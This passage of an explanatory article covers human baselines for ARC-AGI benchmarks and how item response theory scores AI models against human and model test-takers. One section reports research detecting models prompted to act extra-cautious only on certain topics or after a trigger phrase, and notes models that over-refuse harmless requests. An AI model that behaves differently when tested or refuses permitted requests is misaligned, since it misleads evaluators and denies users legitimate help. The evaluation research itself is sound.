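If the true human average on the evaluation sets is only a little above 50%, GPT-5.2 Pro passed it on 11 December 2025 with 54.2%. Scores rose so fast that using a different human average changes this date by at most a couple of months. Using the group result instead of an average changes it much more. The winner of the 2026 competition, Fields Model, reached 91.25% on the private set in December, well above any human average but short of 100%.

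ARC Prize had a narrower purpose for the two-solver rule: to support its claim that people can solve the tasks. The rule is reasonable for that purpose, because a task that two strangers solved in a few minutes is clearly possible without special training. The foundation wants its benchmarks to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and an AI's failure on a task would be meaningless if the task were unsolvable.

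ARC-AGI-2 is considerably harder for people than ARC-AGI-1, but listing 100% beside AI scores as the human result makes it look slightly easier, because the human figure for ARC-AGI-1 is 98%. That 98% was one person's score, and Chollet and colleagues describe many ARC-AGI-1 tasks as solvable by people almost instantly. ARC-AGI-2 tasks took an average of 2.7 minutes, and more than a third of attempts failed.

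The phrase "easy for humans" is also open to objection because a task that only two people in nine solve may be hard, or it may have several reasonable answers of which the designers accept one. Allowing two tries reduces the problem of ambiguity but doesn't remove it. The solve rate can't separate these cases, but the wrong answers can help. If most of the people who failed drew the same grid, either the task is ambiguous or it contains a trap like those in the Austrian contest problems. Judging by the recent AI scores, probably no more than a small share of the tasks are ambiguous, because a system that gets 91% of the private tasks right can't be guessing at arbitrary answers.

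Payment may also have lowered the human scores, because it gave people a reason to skip difficult tasks that an AI system doesn't have. A volunteer who had spent five minutes on a difficult task could keep trying for its $5 or move on to two easier ones in the same time. Most people went through the tasks in order as instructed, but they could give up on a task early.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the counting of actions

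ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things out. Each game has several levels, and the first is deliberately easy.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports human testing three days a week in San Francisco, with pay and 90-minute sessions much the same as before. People could play each game only once. They were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. Ten people tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level. When a game failed, the developer watched replays to find where people got stuck, then revised it. Watching replays is a better use of ten testers than measuring a solve rate, because a few people stopping at the same point can reveal an unclear rule, but ten people are far too few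 to measure difficulty precisely.

A play counted as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, which again excludes people who gave up quickly. The researchers also excluded a small group of participants who rushed, abandoning hard games to try more of the easy ones. They thought these people had misunderstood the payments, but at a flat $5 per game, skipping the hard games is a sensible way to earn more. This behavior suggests that the worry about ARC-AGI-2's incentives is realistic.

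ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* accompanies the release of 342 replays from the 25 public games. All ten people who played the game r11l completed it, while only 6 of 12 completed tr87. ARC Prize highlights these two games, but the full list includes much lower results, such as 2 of 12 for sp80 and 2 of 14 for bp35. The list adds up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or 42%. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. The public games are meant to be easier than the 110 private ones, so the completion rate on the private games is probably lower.

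Completing a whole game is a demanding standard. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players got through six or more of the nine levels, although only two reached the end. ARC Prize therefore scores AI systems by level, and bases the score on how many actions they need:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system can earn up to 115% on a level by taking fewer actions than the baseline, but its total for a game can't exceed 100%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the score, so a system that completes only the first four can get at most 67%.

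Action counts give more information than solve rates from a small group of people. If ten people all complete a level, the solve rate is 100%, even though one may have needed 12 actions and another 60. Counting actions also penalizes a machine that tries everything until something works.

The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among people who completed it. (ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice could set an unreasonably tight standard.) Only two of 14 people completed the final level of bp35, so its baseline comes from those two. A score of 100%, which ARC Prize describes as matching the median human on every level, therefore means matching the median finisher. A typical member of the public, who fails to finish most of the games, would score well below 100%.

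AI systems reached this baseline within months. At launch, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two later models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for that model. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote, while a second harness let it keep its earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

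Faisal reports a similar gap for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the other. The best score with the standard harness is 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2. Whether AI has caught up with people on ARC-AGI-3 therefore depends on the test conditions as well as the choice of baseline.

People could remember their earlier reasoning during the test, while models in the official harness could not, so ARC Prize's statement that both received identical information is true of the instructions but not of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) illustrates the effect with the public game cd82, which 8 of 11 people completed. No leading model had got beyond the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense a long history. The official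 harness is a fair way to compare models from different companies, but the one that preserves reasoning is closer to what the human players had.

Designers can't remove every difference of this kind, but they can report them. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, developers should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. They should also describe the test conditions and any differences from the AI test. If they summarize the human results with something other than the mean or the measure used for the AI score, they should justify that choice. The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 needs such a justification, and it would be more useful to readers next to the average for the same 120 tasks.

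## Fitting an item response model to human answers

The ARC-AGI-2 designers assigned tasks to volunteers at random, so each task went to a roughly similar mix of people and the designers could compare solve rates across tasks. Most difficulty data don't allow this direct comparison. Suppose 60% of a class of first-graders solve one puzzle, and 65% of a class of second-graders solve another. Second-graders do better on identical Math Kangaroo questions (67.6% against 58.8%), so about 69% of them would probably have solved the first puzzle, which makes it the easier of the two despite its lower solve rate.

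That correction is possible only because both grades answered the same contest questions, and their results on those questions show how far apart the grades are. Item response theory (IRT) applies the same reasoning to every item and test-taker at once. It places each person's ability and each item's difficulty on a single scale, and a formula converts the difference between the two into the person's chance of answering correctly.

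### Three models of a correct answer

The simplest IRT model takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the chance that the person solves the item, θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters:

| θ − b | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
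|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The unit of this scale is the *logit*, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, P ÷ (1 − P). Someone one logit more able than a classmate has 2.7 times the classmate's odds on every item. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook derives this by dividing one person's odds by the other's, which cancels out the item's difficulty, b. Treating each grade's average as its solve rate on a single typical question puts the two Kangaroo grades about 0.38 logits apart. Adding 0.38 to the logit of 60% gives the logit of the 69% above.

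In the Rasch model, the number of correct answers contains all the test's information about a person's ability. Two people who each solve 15 of 24 items get the same θ, whichever 15 they solved. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that anyone who measures ability by plain accuracy on a benchmark makes this assumption, usually without checking it.

The *two-parameter model* lets items differ in discrimination as well:

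P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The new symbol, a, is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. When two items have different values of a, which one is harder can depend on the test-taker's ability. For example, one item might have a = 2 and b = 0.5, and another a = 0.5 and b = 0. A person at ability −1 has a 5% chance of success on the first and 38% on the second. At ability 2, the chances are 95% and 73%. Comparing the b values alone can therefore mislead a designer whose AI system is much weaker or stronger than the people who took the test.

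Multiple-choice tests often need a third item value, because even a child with no idea can pick the right option. The *three-parameter model* adds a floor, c:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With five options, blind guessing gives a floor of c = 0.2. A person whose ability equals b then has a 60% chance of answering correctly, halfway between the floor and 100%. The floor, like the simple guessing correction, fails for trap problems such as the Austrian hotel question.

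Published formulas also differ in whether they multiply a by 1.7, and overlooking this can cause large errors. *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed benCHmarking of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Fang and Oberski, 2024) uses item values from TIMSS, an international school test whose formula includes the 1.7 for historical reasons. An item with a = 1 in TIMSS is as steep as one with a = 1.7 in the formulas above, so borrowed item values should be used with the formula they came from.

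### From one solve rate to a difficulty value

Second-graders averaged about 77% on the SMART-101 test puzzles. For a single puzzle with that solve rate, the quickest way to get a difficulty value is to pretend that every child has ability 0 and use the Rasch model:

0.77 = 1 / (1 + exp(b))

b = −ln(0.77 ÷ 0.23) = −1.21

The negative sign means the puzzle is easy for these children. But real children differ in ability. If their abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same 77% gives a b of about −1.4. It gives a b of −0.91 if all the children are at 0 but 20% of those who don't know the answer guess correctly. A difficulty of −1.21 therefore means little unless the paper also gives the model and its assumptions.

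These versions also just put the solve rate on a new scale, which adds no information. IRT becomes useful when it is fitted to many people's answers to many items at once.

### How the fitting works

Fitting starts from the *response matrix*, a table of test-takers by items with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. If a test-taker didn't see an item, that cell can stay blank, and the fitting procedure skips it rather than counting it as wrong. But there must be some overlap in the items that test-takers answer. If one group answers only items 1 to 10, another answers only items 11 to 20, and the second group scores higher, the data can't show whether that group was stronger or had easier items.

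Next, the analyst fixes the scale. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the gaps unchanged, so the answers alone can't determine where zero is. One common choice sets the test-takers' average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above their average. Zero then depends on who took the test, and an ability of 0 among crowdworkers is a different level of skill from an ability of 0 among eighth-graders. Another choice sets the average item difficulty to 0. Exam bodies often convert the result to a different scale, such as one with an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100.

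The third step is to find the item values that make the observed answers most probable. This is difficult because the abilities are also unknown, and each additional person adds another unknown. The usual solution, *marginal maximum likelihood*, treats abilities as draws from a bell curve. According to the online tutorial *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM*, the computer alternates between two calculations. It uses provisional item values to estimate how the test-takers are spread over the ability scale, then uses that spread to improve the item values.

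As a small example of the first calculation, suppose there are only three possible abilities, −1, 0 and 1, and that a quarter, half and a quarter of people have them, respectively. A girl solves an item with b = −1 and misses one with b = 1. Under the Rasch model, the chance of this result is 44% at ability −1, 53% at 0 and 44% at 1. Weighting these chances by how common each ability is, the computer counts her as 0.23 of a person at −1, 0.55 at 0 and 0.23 at 1. After doing this for everyone, it can estimate how many people at each ability tried each item and how many solved it. It then adjusts each item's curve to fit these estimates and repeats the process with the new curves until the values stop changing.

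These calculations multiply the probabilities of a person's separate answers, so they require *local independence*, which means that once ability is known, success on one item does not help predict success on another. Two questions about the same picture can break this rule, because a child who misreads the picture will probably miss both.

Finally, the analyst checks whether the model fits. One standard check compares each answer with the chance that the model gave it:

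infit = sum of (x − P)² ÷ sum of P(1 − P)

Here x is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and both sums run over everyone who tried the item. If the model is right, the result should be close to 1. A related statistic, *outfit*, divides each person's squared error by that person's P(1 − P) and then averages. It is very sensitive to rare, unexpected answers. One miss by a person with a 95% chance of success adds 19 to the sum, while a typical answer adds about 1. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, prefer infit for this reason. They review an item's content if its infit reaches 1.30, and treat values below 0.70 as a sign that the answers are more predictable than the model implies.

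### What an item can measure, and about whom

A fitted item doesn't measure everyone equally well. Its *information* for a person at ability θ, in the two-parameter model, is

I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

Take an item with a = 1.2 and b = 0.5. For a test-taker at ability 0.5, P is 0.5 and the information is 1.44 × 0.25 = 0.36. For one at ability 3, P is 0.953 and the information falls to 0.065. The second test-taker will almost certainly solve the item, so watching it happen reveals little. (With a guessing floor of 0.2, the first figure would drop from 0.36 to 0.24, since some of the successes would be luck.)

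Information adds up over items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √(total information). That makes it possible to work out how long a test must be. For a standard error of 0.3, the total has to reach about 11:

| Ability of test-taker | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 31 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 171 |
| 5 | 0.0065 | about 1,700 |

The main practical problem with using children's puzzles or school exams to measure current AI systems is that the items can be too easy for them. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on 339 of the harder mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam, and Gemini 3 Pro solved all but two (99.4%). Even perfect human difficulty values for all 339 problems would hardly help estimate how much better the model is than the students, because nearly all the problems are far below its level.

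### A scale built from crowdworkers' answers

Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, were the first to build such a scale for language-processing systems from human answers. The task was to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They drew 180 sentence pairs from an existing dataset, 60 of each type. All five of the dataset's original annotators had agreed on the answer for half the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half.

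Lalor and colleagues then recruited 1,000 US-based Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with approval ratings above 97% for each half. Each worker labelled all 90 pairs in a set, which took about half an hour. After removing workers who failed attention checks, the researchers had 983 complete sets of answers for the unanimous pairs and 976 for the others. They didn't know of any fixed minimum sample for IRT, but a study with about a thousand people per item differs greatly from one with nine.

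Recognizing entailment, contradiction and neutrality came out as three separate skills rather than a single ability, so the researchers fitted a scale for each. They threw out six pairs on inspection, including one that treated "soccer" and "football" as different games, which is only true in some countries. They then removed items that fitted badly or had nearly flat curves, refitted the rest, and repeated this between two and six times. They dropped all 30 entailment pairs in the less unanimous half because they could not get a usable scale for them. In the end 124 of the 180 pairs remained, 76 unanimous and 48 not, and none of them needed a guessing floor.

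Lalor and colleagues finally scored an AI system, a neural network of a type called an LSTM, against the workers:

| Items | Accuracy | Ability (θ) | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, unanimous | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45 |
| Contradiction, unanimous | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94 |
| Contradiction, four of five | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96 |
| Neutral, unanimous | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66 |
| Neutral, four of five | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67 |

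The network's best accuracy goes with its lowest standing among people. Nearly everyone solves the unanimous entailment items, so 96.5% is ordinary. On contradictions the network made far more mistakes but still beat almost all the workers. The two sets of contradictions also give similar abilities even though accuracy differs by nine points, which is what a scale that corrects for difficulty should do. (The accuracies cover all the dataset's quality-checked items of each type, while the abilities come only from the items that survived.)

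The entailment result is less certain than it looks, however, because every item on that scale has a difficulty between −3.25 and −1.90, which is too easy to be informative about a system near 0. With at most 30 such items, typical discriminations and the researchers' bell-curve assumption, the standard error is roughly 0.65. The network could reasonably be anywhere from the 21st to the 70th percentile.

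Some pairs may also be ambiguous rather than hard, as may some ARC-AGI-2 tasks. For 28.3% of the 180 pairs, fewer than two-thirds of the workers chose the same label. Checking the model's fit removes only the worst cases.

### Scoring a machine on a human scale

Once the item values a, b and c have been estimated, scoring a machine takes no new human data. The researcher keeps these values fixed, gives the machine the items, and calculates how probable its answers would be at each possible ability. The researcher can then report either the ability that makes the answers most probable or an average over all abilities, with each ability weighted by that probability and by how common it is among people.

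Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, did this for ten models with the official item values of the ENEM, Brazil's national university entrance exam. The exam covers four subject areas with 45 questions each. Some of their results:

| Model | Correct overall | Ability (θ) | Correct in mathematics | Correct in human sciences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
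| o3 | 94.4% | 2.74 | 84.4% | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.4% | 1.27 | 68.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 1.73 | 29.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 63.1% | 1.20 | 20.5% | 82.2% |

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o have almost the same accuracy, yet GPT-4o's estimated ability is nearly half a standard deviation higher. DeepSeek R1's estimate is barely above that of GPT-4o Mini, whose accuracy is 12 points lower. The likely reason is that in the three-parameter model, failing an easy item lowers the ability estimate much more than failing a very hard one. A correct answer to a hard item also raises the estimate less if it is likely to be a guess. For a person at ability 0 and an item with a = 1.5, b = 3 and c = 0.2, about 96% of correct answers would be guesses.

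It makes sense to treat a Brazilian teenager's correct answer to a hard question as a likely guess if they missed easier ones. The same rule may not suit DeepSeek R1, because a reasoning model that solves a hard mathematics problem after missing an easy reading question probably didn't guess. Anyone who needs a model for mathematics would be wrong to conclude from these numbers that GPT-4o is the more capable of the two.

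IRT scoring changes results less for people than for machines, because machines' strengths are so uneven. In *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023), an economic study of the ENEM, the share of correct answers explains 88% of the variation in candidates' IRT scores.

Perfect scores are also a problem, because when a machine solves everything, the ability that best fits its answers is infinite. Taschetto and Fileto report an ability of 2.69 for o3 in human sciences, where it made no mistakes, on the ENEM's usual single-subject scale. That estimate is finite only because the averaging method assumes that very high abilities are rare, as they are among people. Any stronger system would also have got 2.69.

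IRT can also make a comparison more cautious. Nguyen and colleagues scored GPT-4 with Vision on 88 items from the 2011 TIMSS mathematics test for eighth-graders, which random samples of students in 56 countries and regions had taken. The model was clearly ahead of South Korea, the top country, by percentage correct. It was still first on the IRT scale, but its confidence interval overlapped South Korea's because the IRT interval includes uncertainty that a plain percentage leaves out.

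The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) described a shared scale for people and language models as still largely unused, but the approach is becoming more common. *Class of LLMs* places 22 models on the official scale of Brazil's 2025 exam for medical graduates and compares them with the thresholds that apply to the graduates.

### Answer patterns that people rarely produce

Very different sets of answers can produce the same ability estimate. *Person-fit statistics* measure how unusual a particular set is.

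The Rasch model can show which answer patterns are unusual. Suppose an easy item has difficulty b = −1.5 and a hard one has b = 1.5. Among people who solve exactly one of them, the odds that it is the easy one are exp(3), or about 20 to 1, whatever their ability. Anyone might solve only the hard item once, but a test-taker who does so on ten such pairs is probably answering in some way that the model doesn't describe.

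The statistic G counts reversals directly. Sort the items from easiest to hardest and count the pairs in which the test-taker missed the easier item and solved the harder one. Dividing by the largest possible count gives G*, which runs from 0 to 1. For three people who each solve three of five items:

| Answers, easiest item first | Reversed pairs (G) | G* |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right, wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 |
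| Right, wrong, right, right, wrong | 2 | 0.33 |
| Wrong, wrong, right, right, right | 6 | 1 |

All three would have the same ability in the Rasch model. Only the first has a Guttman pattern, in which every item answered correctly is easier than every item answered incorrectly.

Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, used G, G* and two similar statistics to look for cheating with chatbots. They ran ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each on a chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and on the quantitative part of a university entrance exam with more than 4,800 examinees. When chatbot runs made up 5% of the data, all three chatbots had clearly more unusual answer patterns than the people, on both tests and by all four measures. The difference mostly disappeared when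 chatbot runs made up 25%, because these statistics rank the questions by difficulty using the same data, and the chatbots' answers were by then influencing the ranking.

The exact significance levels are somewhat doubtful, since 20 runs of one chatbot are much more alike than 20 students. An odd pattern can also have an innocent cause, such as a learning disability. But other studies support the basic finding. Hanson and Sorenson tested an early version of ChatGPT on chemistry exams, and FSU, their university, reports that it sometimes missed every easier question and solved every hard one. The researchers could identify it almost perfectly from Rasch fit statistics. *GAOKAO-Eval* (2024) likewise found that language models' results on China's university entrance exam didn't follow the human Rasch curve.

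Answers can also misfit by being too regular. Song and Hong fitted a scale to the answers of 6,245 Korean adults who rated their own digital skills, then used it to score answers from a language model playing 1,300 different people. Infit was below 0.70 on 12 of the 14 items, meaning the language model's answers varied less than the scale predicts for people. G would not detect this, since a perfectly regular pattern has no reversals.

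### When the human item values stop applying

Textbooks often describe IRT item values as independent of the sample. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) lists this as the theory's advantage over solve rates. It is true if the model holds, so a weak class and a strong class should then give about the same difficulty estimate b. It applies to a new test-taker only if the same curves also describe that test-taker, and even a thousand human answers that fit the model can't establish that for a machine.

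Suppose a picture puzzle asks which stick lies in the middle of a pile, and children find it so easy that it gets b = −2. An AI system that reasons well but sees badly may fail it every time. If the system is scored with the human values, each failure lowers its estimated ability, as if it lacked the skill that the whole test measures. Psychometricians say that such an item shows *differential item functioning*. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues found many of these items in the same two exams (*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*). On one chemistry question, 92% of the students and 48% of the chatbot runs gave the right answer. On another, the figures were 43% and 92%.

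Säuberli and colleagues tested how well the human curves predict results on items from the NAEP school assessment. For each item, they calculated the chance that a person of average ability would answer correctly. These predictions had a correlation close to 1 with students' actual solve rates. Their correlation with 18 language models' confidence in the correct answers was mostly weak, and it was significantly negative for some fourth-grade history items.

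A researcher can give an AI system that keeps no memory between runs the same puzzle a hundred times and count the successes, which is impossible with a child, who would remember the puzzle. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, this lets researchers measure the chance of success instead of inferring it. A designer could pick several items with nearly equal human difficulty values, run the system 100 times on each, and check whether its solve rates agree to within about ten or fifteen percentage points. If it solves one of these items 98% of the time and another 10% of the time, the human scale does not describe that system, and an ability estimate from that scale would mostly reflect which items happened to be on the test.

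Researchers can also avoid the mismatch by fitting IRT models to AI systems' answers, but the difficulty values then describe what is hard for those systems rather than for people.

### Why per-item totals are not enough

Fitting the model this way requires each person's answers to the individual items. Suppose 100 children in each of two schools try the same two items, and 50 children in each school solve each item. In the first school, the same 50 children solve both. In the second, 50 solve only the first item and the other 50 solve only the second. The first school's results suggest that the two items measure one ability very sharply, while the second school's suggest that no single ability explains both. The per-item totals are identical, so no method can use the totals alone to estimate the items' discrimination or test whether a single scale makes sense.

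Exam bodies often release only totals. Park and colleagues had error rates from hundreds of thousands of South Korean examinees, far more people than most IRT studies have, but the exam authority publishes only the overall rate for each item, so they used those rates directly. The counts that Math Kangaroo USA supplied for the SMART-101 puzzles are also totals. They are enough for the −1.21 calculation, which assumes that all the children are equally able, but not for fitting a two-parameter model.

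A benchmark designer doesn't necessarily need the raw human answers if the exam body has already fitted the model. Nguyen and colleagues say the designer needs a clearly defined human population, the items, and either the human answers or the item values. Many tests don't release their items or the data. Commercial exams such as the SAT keep their items private, and so do tests such as PISA that reuse items to track changes over time. As far as Nguyen and colleagues knew in 2024, only certain years of TIMSS and the related reading test PIRLS qualified among academic tests. The ENEM also qualifies because Brazil publishes its questions, item values and anonymized individual answers.

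More data of this kind is becoming available for AI systems. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, introduce OpenEval, a public collection of models' answers to individual benchmark items. Human answers are much slower and more expensive to collect, so a benchmark designer negotiating with a contest organiser should ask for the anonymized response matrix, with one row per child, even if a table of solve rates would be enough for the first paper.

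## Using AI models in place of human test-takers

Few benchmark designers can afford to collect a thousand people's answers to every item, and contest organisers don't always share their data. Language models can answer thousands of items overnight, so researchers increasingly use them instead of people. They do this in two ways, and the results mean quite different things.

One way is to have the models take the test. A researcher gives a puzzle to 100 models, records which ones solve it, and fits an IRT model to the answers. This measures how hard the puzzle is for machines. The other way is to use a model as Bejar used professional test developers. The model reads the puzzle and its solution, then estimates how hard second-graders would find it. Researchers can't tell whether the estimate is accurate without testing some children.

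### When the models take the test

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted an IRT model to 12 language models' answers to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. They estimated each item's difficulty, discrimination, guessing floor and ceiling, which they call *feasibility*. The ceiling is the highest chance of success that even a very strong model could reach. A vaguely worded question, for example, might have a ceiling of 70%. Their method, PSN-IRT, estimates these values with one neural network for the models and another for the items. On answers held back for testing, it correctly predicted whether a model's answer was right or wrong 80% of the time, compared with 71% to 72% for older ways of fitting the same formula.

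The hardest benchmarks for these models were TheoremQA, Chinese SimpleQA and GPQA Diamond, while the strong models solved many of the items in ARC-C, HellaSwag and HumanEval. Some items had suspiciously high guessing floors, perhaps because the models had seen the answers in training. TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond had many items with low ceilings, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to badly specified questions. According to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), the ceiling was meant to allow for accidental mistakes by able test-takers, but a weakness shared by all the strong models would also lower it, so the questions may not be at fault.

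Twelve answers per item are also very little evidence for estimating four values. Twelve models can produce only 4,096 different patterns of right and wrong answers, so on average about ten of the 41,871 items share each pattern. Nothing in the answers justifies giving two items with the same pattern different difficulties, even if one is a physics problem and the other is about everyday life. Averages over a whole benchmark are more believable than the values for a single item.

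Zhou and colleagues then used the item values to pick a shorter test. With all the items, the ranking of the strong models agreed only weakly with a ranking based on human preferences (a Kendall correlation of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). With the 1,000 most informative items, the correlation rose to 0.90. These figures are consistent with a ranking of seven models in which eight of the 21 pairs were in the wrong order before the selection and one was afterwards. The improvement is large, but there were only seven models, and their own answers helped choose the items.

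An item's discrimination, like its difficulty, depends on who took the test. Picking the 1,000 items with the highest discrimination worked badly because the strong models' scores on them did not vary. The researchers had deliberately added four weak models to the pool, and these items separated the weak models from the strong ones.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger pool of 192 models on 5,255 items from eight safety benchmarks and kept the 5,067 items on which the models' results differed. A "correct" answer is a safe one, such as refusing to help with a crime, so a difficult item is one on which few models behave safely. Three separate traits explained 77% of the variation in the models' abilities: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Models that did well at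 refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful (correlations between −0.67 and −0.77). These two results would partly cancel out in a single average safety score.

The fitted values also made shorter tests possible. Three tests of 25 items each recovered the three traits, and for several benchmarks, about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score. To test whether they could detect models that behave differently when being tested, the researchers prompted models to be extra cautious only on certain topics or after a trigger phrase, then used a person-fit statistic to look for odd answer patterns. Their online summary, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reports that this caught 90% of the topic-specific cases and 97% of the trigger-phrase cases, while wrongly flagging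 10% of ordinary models. It worked less well on models that were extra cautious everywhere, because their answers looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability.

None of these uses requires human difficulty values. For example, a company that wants to know which questions separate its models doesn't need to know what share of eight-year-olds would answer them safely.

### Too few models and too many items

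Psychometricians developed IRT for tests with thousands of people and perhaps a few dozen items. AI benchmarks often have the opposite shape. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, used simulations to find out how much this matters. They took item values and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial tables of answers. Since they had set the true values themselves, they could check whether the fitting recovered them. They covered 18,000 conditions, with three common IRT models and four fitting methods:

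- marginal maximum likelihood, the usual method for human tests;
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values instead of one best set;
- variational inference, which approximates those plausible values to save computing time;
- a pair of neural networks of the kind used in PSN-IRT.

The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The scalable methods could handle the size, but they could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities didn't follow a bell curve. A benchmark with 40,000 items is too large for the classical methods, and few research groups have the large, well-spread pool of models that the scalable methods need. Jiang and colleagues therefore say that trustworthy use of IRT depends on having enough models and running diagnostic checks.

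An item's difficulty can be hard to estimate when the models' abilities are clustered. Suppose a pool has six weak models at ability −2, six strong ones at 2, and none in between. All the weak models fail a certain item and all the strong ones solve it. If the item has a discrimination of 3, this result would occur about 75% of the time with a difficulty of either −1 or 1, and nearly always with a difficulty of 0. The answers therefore don't determine where between the two clusters the item belongs. Adding a few models of middling ability would help, but adding more to either cluster would hardly make a difference.

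A perfect split like this one also prevents a finite estimate of the item's discrimination, because the fit keeps improving as the item's curve gets steeper. In a school exam with thousands of students, at least one able student will nearly always get the item wrong, which prevents a perfect split. With only 12 models, one can easily happen by chance.

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that a two-parameter model fitted to results from only 15 AI models did not converge. Its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. At the average discrimination it estimated, the strongest AI model's odds of success on an item would be about 70 million times the weakest's. The paper cites 200 test-takers as the classical minimum for this kind of model. The simpler Rasch model did converge, and it ranked the AI models in the same order as their ordinary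 scores.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that item values estimated from nearly 200 models still needed correction. They split the models into random halves, fitted each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another, so most of what had made them look like the best items was luck. When the researchers added *priors*, starting assumptions that make extreme values unlikely, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. The check needs no new data, so anyone who publishes item values from a pool of models could report it.

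Running a model repeatedly can reduce the noise in its results but doesn't add a new test-taker, as Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. In their simulations, the uncertainty of the item values fell with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models. By that rule, item values from 12 models are about nine times as uncertain as values from the thousand or so workers who answered each of Lalor and colleagues' items.

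The probability a model assigns to the correct option adds some information, because 0.55 and 0.99 would otherwise both count as the same correct answer. In the same simulations, starting from 100 models scored only as right or wrong, adding 50 models with known probabilities improved the item values slightly more than adding another 100 scored only as right or wrong. But these probabilities aren't available for many commercial models, and a model that reasons before answering has no single probability to use.

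A large pool of models may contain fewer independent test-takers than it seems to, and closely related models give much less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Takayama and Shimizu applied their method to 6,544 models' results on MMLU, nearly all from a public leaderboard of open models. Many entries on such a leaderboard are modified copies of a few originals, and models derived from Mistral showed a distinct response pattern.

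Sun and colleagues also used small pools to estimate the difficulty values with which they checked the spread of 25 benchmarks. They used 12 models for most benchmarks, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and had results from 15 to 66 models for benchmarks of multi-step agent tasks. Such a wide range of sizes helps to avoid clusters. They also ran three standard checks that the computation had converged, but each item's difficulty can still be very uncertain after convergence.

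### Difficulty values that go out of date

Even a perfect fit describes only the models in the pool. It also covers only the items those models have tried, as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) points out. And it goes out of date sooner than a fit to second-graders' results would, because the population of AI models changes much faster.

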